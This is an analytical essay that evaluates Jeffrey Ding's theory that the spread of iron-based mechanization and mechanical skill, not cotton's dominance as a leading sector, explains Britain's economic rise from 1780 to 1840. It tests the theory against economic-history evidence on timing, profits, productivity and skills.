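# Britain's First Industrial Revolution in Jeffrey Ding's theory of technology diffusion and great-power rise

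## What does Ding claim about Britain's rise, and which theory does he oppose?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that Britain became the leading economy of the early nineteenth century because machinery spread through many of its industries. He opposes the usual account in international relations, which credits Britain's dominance of a few new industries, above all cotton. Ding thinks getting a machine into ordinary use across a whole economy matters more than inventing it or being the first to make a fortune from it. He developed the argument in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), whose fourth chapter is about Britain.

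Ding dates the First Industrial Revolution from 1780 to 1840. Powered machines and factories took over work that people had done by hand, often at home, and for the first time large numbers of people saw a lasting improvement in their standard of living. Most of the famous inventions came a little before 1780. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny (1764) let one worker spin several threads at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame (1769) spun cotton by water power. James Watt's steam engine (1769) burned far less coal than earlier engines for the same work, and Henry Cort's puddling process (1784) turned brittle pig iron into workable wrought iron, cheaply and in bulk.

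Nobody in this debate doubts that the inventions mattered. The quarrel is over how they turned into a national lead.

### Leading-sector theory

Leading-sector theory holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries based on major inventions. The country's firms make most of the breakthroughs, and foreign firms can't match them for a while, so they can charge more than a competitive market would allow. These monopoly profits are largest while the industry is young, before foreigners learn to copy and the advantage shrinks. Ding points out that the theory takes the product life cycle, a model of how a single firm's product ages in the market, and applies it to nations.

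The economic historian Walt Rostow first formulated the theory, placing a British "take-off" in the last two decades of the eighteenth century. Scholars of great-power rivalry then adapted it. Robert Gilpin and William Thompson both dated Britain's ascent to the late 1700s, and Thompson and his co-author George Modelski, who study long cycles of world leadership, expected growth in cotton and iron to peak in the 1780s. The historian Paul Kennedy popularized the idea with *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, according to an IMF review of Ding's book (2024). The economist Joseph Schumpeter had made a stronger claim before any of them, writing that English industrial history between 1787 and 1842 could be "almost resolved into the history of a single industry", cotton.

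Ding's version of the leading-sector theory is simpler than some of the originals, as he partly concedes in his thesis. Thompson associates leading sectors with spillovers into the rest of the economy, and Modelski and Thompson date the steam engine's fast growth to between 1815 and 1850. A theory that allows for spillovers and the late growth of steam starts to resemble Ding's own, so he has to define it more narrowly before he can test it.

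### GPT diffusion theory

Ding starts from the general-purpose technology (GPT), a concept he takes from economists. A GPT keeps improving, and it has many different uses in many industries, unlike the screw, which people use almost everywhere but always to fasten things. It also prompts further inventions in the industries that use it, so nobody can calculate its value from the cost it saves in the old way of doing things. Electricity is the standard example. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor and engineers could redesign the layout of the whole plant.

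In Ding's theory, firms in other advanced countries can soon copy or license a new technology, so inventing it doesn't by itself give a great power much of a lead. The technology also takes a long time to raise productivity. The first dynamo fit for industry appeared in the 1870s, but Ding dates the main boost to manufacturing productivity to the 1920s, because electrification also needed power stations, new factory layouts and retrained workers. During this delay, the technology spreads from industry to industry, and each industry has to adapt it to its own needs.

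Ding argues that how fast a technology spreads depends on the fairly ordinary skills of the people who install, adapt and maintain machines. He calls the schools, associations and training that produce such people "skill infrastructure". In his account, the country that spreads the technology most widely has faster productivity growth than its rivals for decades, and this lead does not end as soon as a competitor copies the machine.

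Ding attributes Britain's rise mainly to mechanization, the spread of production by machines increasingly made of iron. As demand for these machines grew, iron foundries made better tools for building them, a mechanical engineering trade developed around those tools, and machines spread into farming, food processing and printing as well as textiles.

### Where the theories part company

In his thesis, Ding turns the disagreement into predictions about when the new technologies affected Britain's position, what gave Britain its advantage, and how many industries shared in the growth.

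| | Leading-sector theory | GPT diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate technologies | Cotton textiles, iron, the building of steam engines | Iron-based mechanization, the steam engine, the factory system |
| Timing | A significant effect before 1815 | A significant effect only after 1815 |
| Source of advantage | A British monopoly on innovation, with profits from production and exports | Wider adoption in Britain of technology that rivals also had |
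| Breadth of growth | Productivity gains in a few industries | Productivity gains across many industries |

Both theories give iron and steam a role in Britain's rise, so evidence that iron was important does not show which theory is right. That depends on whether iron raised Britain through the profits ironmasters made abroad, as leading-sector theory holds, or through the use of iron machines in other trades, as Ding argues.

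The test is also more forgiving than the table suggests. Ding joins the candidates in each prediction with "and/or", so a theory can pass if just one of its three technologies behaves as expected. This leniency applies to both theories, but Ding relies on it. He sets aside the steam engine and the factory system, which spread too late to explain Britain's lead, and bases his case on mechanization.

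### When did Britain take the lead?

Ding wants to explain an economic power transition, in which one great power replaces another as the most productive major economy. Testing a prediction about its timing requires a date for the transition. China had the world's largest economy throughout these years, but size alone did not make it the leader, because its output had to support a very large and poor population. Britain's competitors were France and the Netherlands, and the Dutch were in the lead.

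According to the thesis, Dutch income per head was about 35% above Britain's in 1760, and Britain first overtook the Netherlands in 1808. By 1840, Britain's figure was about 75% above France's but only about 10% above the Netherlands'.

The 1808 date for the overtaking is imprecise because it rests on a year or two of Dutch data between a change of series and a gap, at a time when Napoleon's blockade was choking Dutch trade. Ding took his figures from the 2020 release of the Maddison Project Database, the standard collection of long-run income estimates. A footnote in his thesis records that this release has no Dutch figures between 1808 and 1815. In the newest release, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023*, the Dutch series before 1807 still links to estimates for Holland alone, the richest province, according to documentation reproduced in Our World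 in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024). The compilers also warn that no official statistics fully cover national income anywhere before 1900.

Comparing years further apart reduces the effect of a single bad year. The Wikipedia table *List of regions by past GDP (PPP) per capita*, a secondhand selection of Maddison estimates, puts Dutch income per head about 25% above Britain's in 1800 and Britain's about 15% above the Dutch figure in 1850. That agrees with Ding's broad claim that the change came after 1800. But between those years, British income per head rises by about 30% while the Dutch figure falls by about 10%. Some of the fall may come from a switch in the data between Holland and the whole country. If any of it is real, Britain took the lead partly because Dutch income fell.

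A different method gives a compatible date for when Britain overtook the Netherlands. In *Comparing Productivity in the Netherlands, France, UK and US, ca. 1910*, Frankema, Smits and Woltjer (2010) started from the output of farms, mines and factories around 1910, valued at producers' prices. They put Dutch income per head at 52% of the American level, compared with 76% in Maddison's most recent estimate at the time. Their figure for British income was also lower, but by much less. Projecting the lower Dutch figure backwards reduces the estimates for earlier years too, which moves Britain's overtaking from about 1850, the conventional date when they wrote, to before 1820. They also note that some historians place it in the eighteenth century.

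Taken literally, Ding's dividing line of 1815 doesn't fit with Britain overtaking the Dutch in 1808, because Britain would have moved ahead before the cause he proposes had made any significant difference. On his own figures, roughly three-quarters of the change in Britain's position relative to the Netherlands between 1760 and 1840 had already happened by 1808. Ding could reply that he treats 1815 as a rough cut-off, and that he is trying to explain growth that stayed well above that of Britain's rivals, which he places in the 1820s and after. War also distorts the comparison, since a 25% Dutch lead that disappears within eight years looks more like a collapse in trade than an effect of mechanization. These points are fair, but they narrow the claim. Mechanization may explain why Britain's lead lasted and grew, but it does much less to explain how Britain first drew level.

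Industrial output points to an earlier lead, at least over Belgium and France. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated manufacturing output per head on a scale where Britain in 1900 equals 100:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 16 | 25 | 64 |
| Belgium | 9 | 10 | 14 | 28 |
| France | 9 | 9 | 12 | 20 |

Ding plays down Britain's lead in 1800 because Bairoch allowed a margin of error of 25 to 30% for that year, and the gap with France falls within it. But the ranges barely overlap at 30%, where the British figure could be as low as 11.2 and the French as high as 11.7, and they don't overlap at 25%. The lead would vanish only if both estimates were wrong by nearly 30%, in opposite directions.

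Ding's other complaint, that Bairoch left out mining and construction, is stronger. The index also measures how much a country manufactured, not how efficiently. Other industrial figures in the thesis suggest a later date but don't establish one. Industry employed 33% of Dutch workers and 22% of British workers in 1700, and 28% and 33% in 1820. With no figures in between, Britain's share could have overtaken the Dutch share at almost any point in those 120 years. Estimates of total industrial production support Ding more, since they put the peak of British growth in the mid-1820s.

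Ding puts most weight on total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour, capital and land. In Britain it grew by 0.30% a year from 1780 to 1831 and by 0.75% a year from 1831 to 1873. Growth clearly accelerated, but these figures don't show when, because 1831 is only the boundary between two averaging periods. They are equally compatible with an upturn in 1815 or 1830, and the second period runs three decades past the end of the revolution in Ding's dating. The evidence comparing Britain with France is thinner and fits his argument less well. A footnote in the thesis mentions tentative estimates that Britain already had a substantial productivity lead by 1815.

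Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, find that British productivity grew continuously from as early as the middle of the seventeenth century, and that this accounted for almost all the growth in income per head between the 1690s and the 1830s. This is compatible with Ding's report that technological change supplied only 8 to 10% of Britain's growth between 1780 and 1801. Ding's percentage refers to total output, which rose largely because the population did, so a small part of total growth can still be most of the growth per person.

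Even so, Broadberry and Zhai's findings make it hard to date the start of British productivity growth to the decades after 1815. Productivity had been rising for well over a century before Cort began puddling iron, though growth could still have accelerated after 1815.

### What the claim leaves out

In a 2025 podcast from the think tank ECIPE, Ding said he does not claim that his book is the "end-all be-all" explanation of why Britain became a great power. He examines the narrower question of how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. He therefore uses the British case to compare accounts of technology's role, not to weigh technology against colonies, slavery, overseas trade or population. In the thesis, he also considers two further explanations, foreign military threats and the way a country organizes its capitalism, but both also concern how states come to adopt or develop technology.

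Total factor productivity growth is the growth that remains after economists have counted the contributions of labour, capital and land. Broadberry and Zhai include in it the opening of new markets and the movement of work out of farming, along with new techniques. A merchant fleet that found new customers for British goods could therefore raise the figure without any new machines. Ding can show that mechanization fits the timing of Britain's productivity growth better than cotton does without showing how much of that growth came from technology.

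## Was it machinery or cotton that put Britain ahead?

Cotton was the most spectacular British industry of the period. In his thesis, Ding cites estimates that its output grew by 2,200% between 1770 and 1815, and that its share of Britain's major exports rose from 1% in 1750 to almost 40% in 1801. He argues that dominating even this industry did not make Britain the leading economy, because cotton grew at the wrong time, earned too little and accounted for too little of the growth in productivity. That argument is stronger than his argument that machinery put Britain ahead.

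### Cotton slowed while iron sped up

The evidence on timing comes mainly from the economic historians David Greasley and Les Oxley, who estimated trend growth in 26 industries that made up about 60% of British industrial production. After 1815, overall growth rose from 2% a year to a peak of 3.8% by 1825. Cotton had been slowing since the 1780s, so Greasley and Oxley thought it probably did not play the major part in this upswing. Iron's growth climbed from the 1780s to a peak of about 5.3% a year in the 1840s. Ding concludes that cotton grew in an early burst, as a leading sector would, while iron built up over a long period, as a general-purpose technology would.

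But cotton's growth was slowing from a very high rate. Ding concedes in a footnote to his thesis that cotton's trend growth stayed above industry's as a whole until 1860. The economic historian Harley (2019) reports in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* that cotton output and exports rose more than fivefold between 1815 and 1840. That is over 6.5% a year, so in the decades when iron was supposedly taking over, cotton was growing faster than iron's peak rate.

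An industry's contribution to total growth is its own growth rate multiplied by its share of output. Cotton made up about 8% of industrial production in 1815. Growing at 6.5% a year, it would have added roughly half a percentage point to industrial growth that peaked at 3.8%, which is too little to explain the upswing. Greasley and Oxley's conclusion still holds. But the iron industry was smaller than cotton and grew more slowly, so its direct contribution must have been even smaller. Iron's growth sped up at about the same time as the rest of industry's, which could simply mean that growing industries were buying more iron.

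The history of machine-making is better evidence for mechanization. By the end of the eighteenth century, Britain had John Wilkinson's boring mill of 1774, which cut accurate cylinders, and Henry Maudslay's all-iron lathe, but such tools stayed fairly crude until about 1815. Engineers improved and standardized them over the next two decades. Mechanical engineering's share of British patents rose from 18% in the 1780s to 34% in the 1830s. This fits Ding's prediction of a delayed effect only loosely, because industrial growth peaked around 1825, before either mechanical patents or the iron industry did.

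### Why steam and factories drop out

Ding sets steam aside because it spread slowly. Manchester, a booming industrial town, had only about 32 steam engines in 1800, and reliable high-pressure engines were not profitable in textile mills until the early 1840s. Even in the 1870s, most steam power was in mining and cotton. Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, calls steam's effect on productivity before 1830 "trivial" and dates its greatest effect to after 1850, nearly a century after Watt's patent. Early engines burned too much coal, and water power mattered more to British industry until about 1830.

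Factories also spread unevenly. By the 1850s, the textile industry had nearly 5,000 factories, powered by steam or water. In the first decades of the century, small workshops and people working at home still did most of the metalworking and engineering, and some trades kept sending part of their work out to households long after that.

In his thesis, Ding rejects the factory system as an explanation, but two reviews of the finished book suggest that he accepts it there. The IMF review says that he credits "the adoption of the factory system" along with mechanization, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) also lists both. Either Ding changed his mind for the book or the reviewers mistook an explanation he was only considering for his conclusion. Textile firms were the first to adopt the factory, so if his argument relied on factories, it would rely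 largely on cotton mills.

### Who profited from cotton?

According to leading-sector theory, cotton should have enriched Britain through exports. Ding answers with an estimate from the historian Douglas Farnie. Between 1800 and 1860, both the value of British exports and national income roughly tripled. Cotton accounted for 43% of the increase in exports but only 8% of the increase in income.

The two figures are so far apart because exports were a modest part of the economy. They made up 13% of the demand for British industrial goods in 1770 and 16% in 1841, according to the thesis. Crafts gives a larger share, but still only a quarter of industrial output in 1851.

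Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles During the Industrial Revolution* checks for monopoly profits more directly, using three sets of account books from cotton firms. Arkwright and his partners made large profits for more than a decade while his patent on the water frame lasted. Then competitors copied the machine, the patent lapsed in the early 1780s, and prices collapsed. After allowing for inflation, a pound of fine yarn cost over 90% less in the late 1810s than in the late 1780s. By 1787 the industry was asking the government for protection against Indian cloth.

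The three firms earned respectable returns at best:

- Cardwell and Birley, which organized weaving, averaged 11.4% a year on its capital between 1777 and 1809, after a deduction for the partners' work as managers.
- Samuel Greg's spinning mill at Quarry Bank averaged between 10% and 13% from 1797 to 1815, after management pay and wear on the machinery.
- William Gray and Sons, another spinner, recorded an average loss of £261 a year between 1801 and 1810, though this probably leaves out interest paid to the family.

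Long-term lenders to Cardwell and Birley received 5% at much less risk, so Harley sees no sign of "super profits" after the 1780s. Three firms are a small sample, but all three were successful, and including the many that failed would probably lower the average. A bigger limitation is that neither spinning firm's accounts begin before 1796, while leading-sector theory predicts the largest profits at the very start. Arkwright's fortune supports that prediction for the 1770s, but cotton made up only about 1% of industrial production in 1770, which is a problem for the theory.

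Low profits for firms don't prove that the country gained little, since workers or customers might have gained instead. Harley's later paper explains why many of the gains went abroad. British firms competed with one another, so when their costs fell, their prices fell too, and foreign customers got cheap cloth. Between 1800 and 1850, the price of British exports relative to imports dropped by nearly half, so Britain had to ship far more cloth to buy the same amount of grain or sugar. British consumers also gained from cheaper cloth, but they would have had most of that gain even if Britain had exported none.

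Harley considers one way Britain could have exploited its dominance after all. The Corn Laws taxed imported grain, which left foreigners with less money to spend on British goods. That may have limited textile exports and kept their price up, as a monopolist would. But the laws also limited exports of British goods that had strong foreign competitors, which probably cancelled most of the benefit.

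Iron and steam engines are even less likely sources of monopoly profit. Iron fell from 11% of manufactured exports in the mid-1790s to 2% twenty years later, and for most of the eighteenth century Britain imported more bar iron than it made. Boulton and Watt, the firm that held Watt's patent, sold only 110 engines abroad between 1775 and 1825. French firms had built 759 of the estimated 946 engines at work in France by 1833.

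All this counts against leading-sector theory, but Ding still has to show that Britain's advantage lay in using machinery more widely than its rivals. His evidence for this is mostly testimony. Two French travellers, F. and A. de la Rochefoucauld-Liancourt, wrote in 1786 that the English made "almost all things" of cast iron, and that the French were "most deficient" in ironworking. The historian Peter Mathias observed that the most advanced machines reached the Continent quickly, but everyday competence with ordinary machinery spread there more slowly.

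These witnesses are well informed, but the travellers wrote nearly thirty years before Ding thinks mechanization had a significant effect. He also doesn't give figures for how many iron machines Britain, France and the Netherlands used. Those figures would show how large the gap was and whether it widened after 1815.

He also predicts that Britain did not dominate the inventions behind its GPTs, but the evidence is mixed. By one count, Britain produced 44% of the world's major innovations between 1811 and 1849, twice the American share. The Jacquard loom, chlorine bleaching and a continuous paper-making machine came from France. But the inventions closest to iron-based mechanization, Cort's puddling process, Wilkinson's mill and Maudslay's lathe, were all British. Britain seems to have led in both inventing and using machinery, so it is hard to tell which gave it the advantage.

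### How many industries became more productive?

Ding's argument depends on productivity having risen in many industries. Economic historians have debated for decades whether it did. Ding presents two estimates, one by Deirdre McCloskey and one by Nicholas Crafts, of where Britain's productivity growth came from between 1780 and 1860. Both separate a "modernized" group of industries from the rest.

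| Share of national productivity growth | McCloskey (1981) | Crafts (1985) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 15% | 25% |
| Iron | 2% | 3% |
| Other modernized industries (other textiles, canals, railways, shipping) | 27% | 45% |
| Agriculture | 10% | 17% |
| Everything else | 46% | 10% |

Industries outside the modernized group supplied 56% of the growth by McCloskey's figures and 27% by Crafts's. The shares differ because Crafts kept McCloskey's estimates for cotton, iron and farming and changed only the national total.

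To see how that produces such different shares, call McCloskey's national total 100 units. The modernized industries supply 44 and agriculture 10, which leaves 46 for everything else. Crafts thought the economy had grown more slowly, and his total is about 60 units on the same scale. Subtracting the same 44 and 10 leaves only 6. The share of everything else therefore falls from 46% to 10%, while cotton's share rises from 15% to 25% because its 15 units are unchanged.

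Ding objects that this is like lowering an estimate of all the jobs created in a country, leaving the manufacturing figure unchanged, and then concluding that services created few. His objection is fair, because Crafts's method assigns the entire revision to the unmeasured industries, and Crafts later conceded that they may have improved more than he had allowed. But neither his figure nor McCloskey's 46% directly measures what happened in printing, brewing or hat-making. McCloskey's is also what remains after the measured industries are subtracted from a national total, so it would be too high if that total was too high. Harley reports that the slower growth estimates, with some improvements, are now the consensus.

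Leading-sector theory, in the very strict version Ding tests, fails on both sets of figures. It predicts that productivity growth was limited to cotton, iron and steam-engine building, yet cotton and iron together account for only 28% of it even on Crafts's estimate. But Crafts's figures also imply that about three-quarters of the growth came from textiles, iron and transport. If that is right, machinery had not done much for the rest of the economy.

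### What can exports reveal?

Temin (1997), in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, tried to make up for the missing data by looking at trade. He used David Ricardo's principle that countries export the goods they are relatively good at making. If only a few industries such as cotton and iron had improved, British glass or carriages would have become expensive compared with British cloth. Britain should then have become less competitive in those goods and begun to import them. Ding reports that Temin instead found that other manufactured exports kept pace with cotton throughout the first half of the nineteenth century, and that Britain had a clear advantage in goods as varied as arms, carriages, glass and machinery.

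Harley and Crafts (2000) replied in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* that an economy in which only a few industries had improved could have produced the same exports. They built a mathematical model of the whole economy, in which prices adjust until supply matches demand and exports pay for imports.

Britain's population grew about two and a quarter times between 1770 and 1840, but its farmland did not, so it had to import more food and export more to pay for it. Cotton alone couldn't pay for these imports, because its price kept falling as Britain sold more of it. Other industries therefore had to export more too, even if they were no better at making things than before.

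Crafts and Harley (2002), in *Precocious British Industrialization*, used a later version of the model to estimate how much food imports mattered. They kept the technology of 1841 but held food imports at their 1770 volume, about 15% of the actual 1841 amount. Industrial exports in the model fell by around 40%.

The reply greatly weakens Temin's test. Glassmakers may have become more productive, but growing glass exports no longer show that they did. The model also depends on assumptions about how readily buyers and producers respond to prices. Harley acknowledges that he and Crafts did not estimate these statistically, though plausible alternatives made little difference. Temin's five-page response, also called *Simulating the two views of the British Industrial Revolution* (2000), appeared in the same issue of the journal. In his thesis, Ding uses Temin's finding as evidence that growth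 was broad, without discussing the Harley-Crafts explanation.

### Patents and links between industries

Ding acknowledges that broad growth alone would not prove him right, because better banks or a change in attitudes could also have helped many industries at once. He also needs evidence that machinery caused the growth.

Sara Horrell and her colleagues compiled an input-output table for 1841, which records what each of 17 industries bought from and sold to the others. They found that the two metal industries had the strongest links with the rest of the economy, counting purchases and sales together. This makes metal a plausible route for improvements to spread. But a table for a single year can't show improvements spreading, and a strong link means only that industries bought and sold a lot.

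Textiles accounted for 15% of all British patents between 1711 and 1850, more than any other industry. When the same patents are sorted by technique instead of industry, almost 50% are linked to mechanical technology. The two counts overlap, because a patent for a spinning machine can appear in both. But even if every textile patent was mechanical, about 70% of the mechanical patents must have been for something else, provided that the first count classed textile machines under textiles.

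Patents for farm equipment, brewing equipment and shipbuilding rose sharply in the 1790s, in step with those for textile machinery. This is Ding's best evidence that mechanical ideas reached well beyond cotton, although patents record inventions and his theory is about the use of technology.

### Separating machinery from cotton

Iron accounts for only 2 or 3% of productivity growth in either estimate, but those figures cover only improvements in making iron. When a printer bought a better iron press and produced more pages per worker, any productivity gain counted as a gain in printing. Ding's theory is built on iron machinery, so his argument depends on these indirect effects. Outside textiles and transport, they would appear under agriculture and "everything else".

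The rest of productivity growth, somewhere between 27% and 56%, has to be divided between machinery and other causes. Harley lists better roads, mixed farming and the use of coal for heat among the improvements that had been raising British productivity since before the Industrial Revolution. No one has measured how much machinery contributed to these industries in Britain, or whether it contributed less in France or the Netherlands. Its reach seems to have been still limited in 1851, when, by Crafts's count, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4% of British workers, less than a third of those in industry. Much of the remaining industrial work was in traditional trades.

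The textile industry was also a main user of the new machines. In the second half of the eighteenth century, textile machinery and power sources made up around 40% of patents for capital goods, the equipment that other businesses use. Cotton contributed 15 to 25% of productivity growth, largely through mechanized spinning and, later, weaving. Ding can count this as mechanization in one of many industries, and Rostow as the achievement of a leading sector.

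Evidence from industries unrelated to cotton would separate the two explanations better. If British printers, brewers and farmers adopted machinery sooner than French ones and became more productive as a result, leading-sector theory could not explain that gain through cotton. The patent counts show that British inventors were working on machines for these trades, but not how many printers, brewers or farmers bought them.

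## Why did machinery spread further in Britain than in France or the Netherlands?

Ding argues that machinery spread further in Britain because it had more people who could build, install and repair iron machines. In the eighteenth century, technical knowledge crossed borders easily through patent specifications, letters between scientific societies and foreign visits to British workshops. Practical skill was harder to move because nobody could write most of it down. Furnacemen took years to learn how their local coal burned, and metalworkers learned by practice to file a casting to an exact shape. A country that wanted British skill in heavy ironwork or machine-building almost always had to bring in British workers.

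France could therefore acquire a famous machine and still struggle with the everyday equipment of ordinary workshops, which Mathias called "diffused average technology".

Even famous inventors depended on the skilled workers around them. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) describes how Watt built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768 but could not get a cylinder that fitted properly. He made progress only after moving in 1774 to Birmingham, a town full of metalworkers. A Frenchman named Senot designed a screw-cutting lathe a few years before Henry Maudslay did, but nobody ever built it, according to *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’* (Mokyr, 2021).

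### Schools and associations

Ding does not think Britain had enough mechanics at the start. In 1848 the president of the Institution of Civil Engineers recalled that cast iron and new machines had "called for more workmen than the millwright class could supply". Millwrights were the craftsmen who built and repaired watermills and windmills.

In Ding's account, British institutions then caught up. Associations for engineers multiplied in the 1820s, and by 1850 Britain had about 700 mechanics' institutes, which spread technical knowledge among working engineers and helped train new ones. The institutes were part of a network of 1,020 technical associations with about 200,000 members.

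Ding argues that France trained excellent engineers but too few practical ones. Through the mid-1830s, only a third of the graduates of its leading engineering school, the École Polytechnique, went into private business. Britain's advantage did not come from formal education, since its literacy was unremarkable and England had only two universities until 1826. Of 498 British applied scientists and engineers born between 1700 and 1850, 329 had not been to university.

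The comparison is lopsided because the École Polytechnique was an elite school and the mechanics' institutes were not. Its graduates' careers are weak evidence of how many ordinary mechanics France had, and Ding doesn't give that number for either country. France also had middle-level technical schools, the Écoles d'arts et métiers. According to a footnote in the thesis, by the 1860s their graduates made up about 40% of France's trained engineers and technicians, including almost all of the country's mechanical engineers. The footnote also cites the historian Peter Lundgreen, who warns against using hindsight to blame France's economic lag on poor technical education.

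Figures from the 1860s can't show that France had enough mechanics in 1820, but the British totals have much the same weakness because they date from about 1850.

### Where the textile mills grew

Kelly and colleagues tested the importance of skill by comparing England's 41 counties to see why some had large textile industries by 1831 and others did not. To measure skill before most of the mills arrived, they used the 1851 census to count male mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 and over by county of birth. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the 1790s.

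Skill, farm wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained about 70% of the variation between counties in the share of men working in textiles. This share was about 20% higher in a county with 10% more mechanics, and more than 40% lower in one with 10% higher wages. Literacy, local banks and water power added almost nothing to the explanation. Gloucestershire had dominated the woollen industry in the middle of the eighteenth century, but it had few mechanics and lost the trade to West Yorkshire.

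Mills might have attracted mechanics, though, instead of the other way round. To check, Kelly and colleagues used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780. Fees tended to be low where many skilled masters competed for apprentices, so they indicate how much skill a county had before the mills. When Kelly and colleagues predicted skill from these fees alone, the estimated effect of skill rose by about half, but the margin of error was much wider.

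These results support Ding's view that mechanical skill mattered more than schooling, but they fit the rest of his theory less well. Skill explained the growth of textiles, the classic leading sector, but did not help to explain where metalworking grew, which was near coal and in the old metal towns of the West Midlands. Skill also had no effect on food processing, clothing, shoemaking or woodworking, which had mechanized little even by 1851. Kelly and colleagues included those trades as a check, because mechanical skill should not matter where technology had barely changed. But Ding's theory requires machinery to have spread well beyond textiles, and food processing is one of his examples.

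A study of English counties also can't show that Britain had more skill than France. The best evidence that it did is the movement of workers. Highly skilled workers earned considerably less in England than in France, as you'd expect if England had more of them, and some crossed the Channel for the higher pay. Mokyr notes that they began doing so long before the mills. John Holker, an Englishman who became France's inspector general of manufactures in the 1750s, wrote instructions on how to lure British workers. Far more workers went after 1815, and French ironworks paid British puddlers much more than their French colleagues.

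### High wages and cheap coal

Allen (2010) argues instead, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, that inventors developed the new machines in Britain, and businesses bought them, because the machines were profitable there. British wages were high compared with the cost of equipment and, near the coalfields, very high compared with the cost of energy. A machine that used more capital and fuel but less labour could therefore save money in Britain but lose money in France. If Allen is right, training more French mechanics would have done little to spread machinery, because their employers had little reason to buy it.

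In Allen's example of plate glass, coal cut English makers' fuel costs to a sixth of the French level. The director of the French works at Saint-Gobain had thought the English had no chance of competing, because their workers ate meat, drank beer and cost far more to keep. Where labour was cheap, producers used more of it. A silk mill built in Japan around 1870 used European-style machinery but had a man turn a crank to power it, instead of using a water wheel.

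Kelly and colleagues reply that English textile mills grew up where wages were low. Being near coal made no difference once they allowed for skill, and early textile machines needed little power. In 1800 water supplied about 70% of Britain's industrial power and coal only 20%. They also argue that English labourers were better fed and got more done, so an unskilled Englishman cost no more than a Frenchman for the same amount of work.

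The county results don't settle whether Allen is right, because he compares countries. A labourer in Lancashire could earn less than one in the south of England and still cost more than one in France. The productivity argument is a more direct objection, but it depends on how much more work English labourers did.

The two sides partly agree about coal. Kelly and colleagues think cheap coal mattered because it gave Britain centuries of practice in working metal with heat, and they find more mechanics in counties near coalfields. Allen accepts that Britain needed engineering ability to develop the machines. If coal produced much of the skill, part of Britain's advantage came from geology, which Ding's account of institutions leaves out.

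### Did Britain adapt, or did it inherit its advantage?

In Ding's theory, a new technology creates a shortage of skills, institutions adapt to fill it, and the technology then spreads. The dates in Britain don't fit this sequence very well. Most of the mechanics' institutes opened in the 1820s or later, while industrial growth peaked around 1825 on the estimates Ding uses, so the institutes can hardly have trained the workers behind that upswing. They may have multiplied because Britain already had so many mechanics to join them.

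Britain had skilled craftsmen much earlier. *The Wheels of Change* (Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek, 2021) traces them back to the watermills recorded in the Domesday Book of 1086. Districts with more mills in 1086 had more apprentices in 1710–50 training as wrights, the trade that included millwrights, even after allowing for differences in geography. Those districts also had more textile and iron-making work, but no more work than other districts in industries without water-powered machines. The study attributes between 30% and 70% of the mills' effect on industry to the wrights.

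Worsted, a woollen cloth, rarely needed watermills. Its makers moved near the old mill sites only in the second half of the eighteenth century, when they began to use more complex machinery. Mokyr and colleagues take this as evidence that the wrights helped to attract the worsted makers. Their data stop in 1750, so they don't claim to explain directly where the Industrial Revolution happened. France and other countries had watermills too, so medieval mills alone can't explain why Britain pulled ahead.

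Mokyr thinks apprenticeship explains the difference. Across much of Europe, guilds still enforced the contracts between masters and apprentices. In Britain guilds were weak, and masters and families relied mostly on reputation and on respected local people to settle disputes. Growing trades could take on more apprentices quickly. Mokyr's best evidence is that demand for skilled craftsmen rose after 1750 while their pay, relative to that of other workers, rose little or not at all. That suggests the supply kept up, though in 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken many of London's best clockmakers.

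So Britain did adapt, but mostly through apprenticeship, an old institution that nobody had designed for the purpose. Ding mentions research on apprenticeship and medieval watermills, but treats them as deeper causes that he does not try to explain. If he counted apprenticeship as part of Britain's skill infrastructure, he could keep his claim that practical training mattered, but he would weaken his claim that Britain won because it built new institutions to suit the technology. Even the speaker he quotes from 1848 credits a "new class of workmen" and new manufacturing works, and does not mention institutes.

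Ding and Mokyr also differ over how many people mattered. Both look beyond the famous inventors, but Ding stresses a wide pool of average engineers, while Mokyr stresses an elite of exceptionally good craftsmen, perhaps 2% of the workforce.

Where these sources agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. Mokyr wrote or co-wrote the county study, the millwright study and the lecture on apprenticeship, and Ding took his figures for the 1,020 associations and the 498 engineers from Mokyr's earlier work.

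### How large was the advantage over France?

Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, tried to measure how hard it was to learn a field well enough to invent in it, using about 12,500 British patents and 11,000 French ones. Their model assumes that people must spend time learning a field before they can invent. Their estimate of how hard this was is based on how much inventors patented, after allowing for the help that advances in one technology gave to others.

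Learning was easier in Britain for about 80% of technologies, including pipes, pulleys and valves. But France had twice as many people and so more potential inventors. After adjusting for population, Britain was ahead in about half.

They then simulated British and French economies that began with the same technology. Without any exchange between them, Britain would have grown about one percentage point a year faster for the first two decades. When the French could use British technology and learn from British inventions, the gap shrank to about half a point, and after three decades it was only 0.1 points. British industry actually grew 0.6 to 1.2 points a year faster than French industry in the decades after 1815.

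In one result that supports Ding's theory, much of Britain's simulated advantage came from its strength in technologies that many industries used, such as steam engines. If Britain had only had lower learning costs on average, its lead would have been much smaller.

The other results support Ding's theory less. The study measures an advantage in inventing machines, not in using them. It also finds that French producers used British technology a good deal, but that inventors in each country learned fairly little from the other's patents. Ding argues nearly the reverse, that ideas travelled easily and the ability to use machines did not. And if the simulation starts in the 1770s, the decade to which Rosenberger and colleagues date the start of the Industrial Revolution, most of the advantage has gone by about 1800. Easier learning would then explain little of the growth gap after 1815, the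 gap Ding cares about most.

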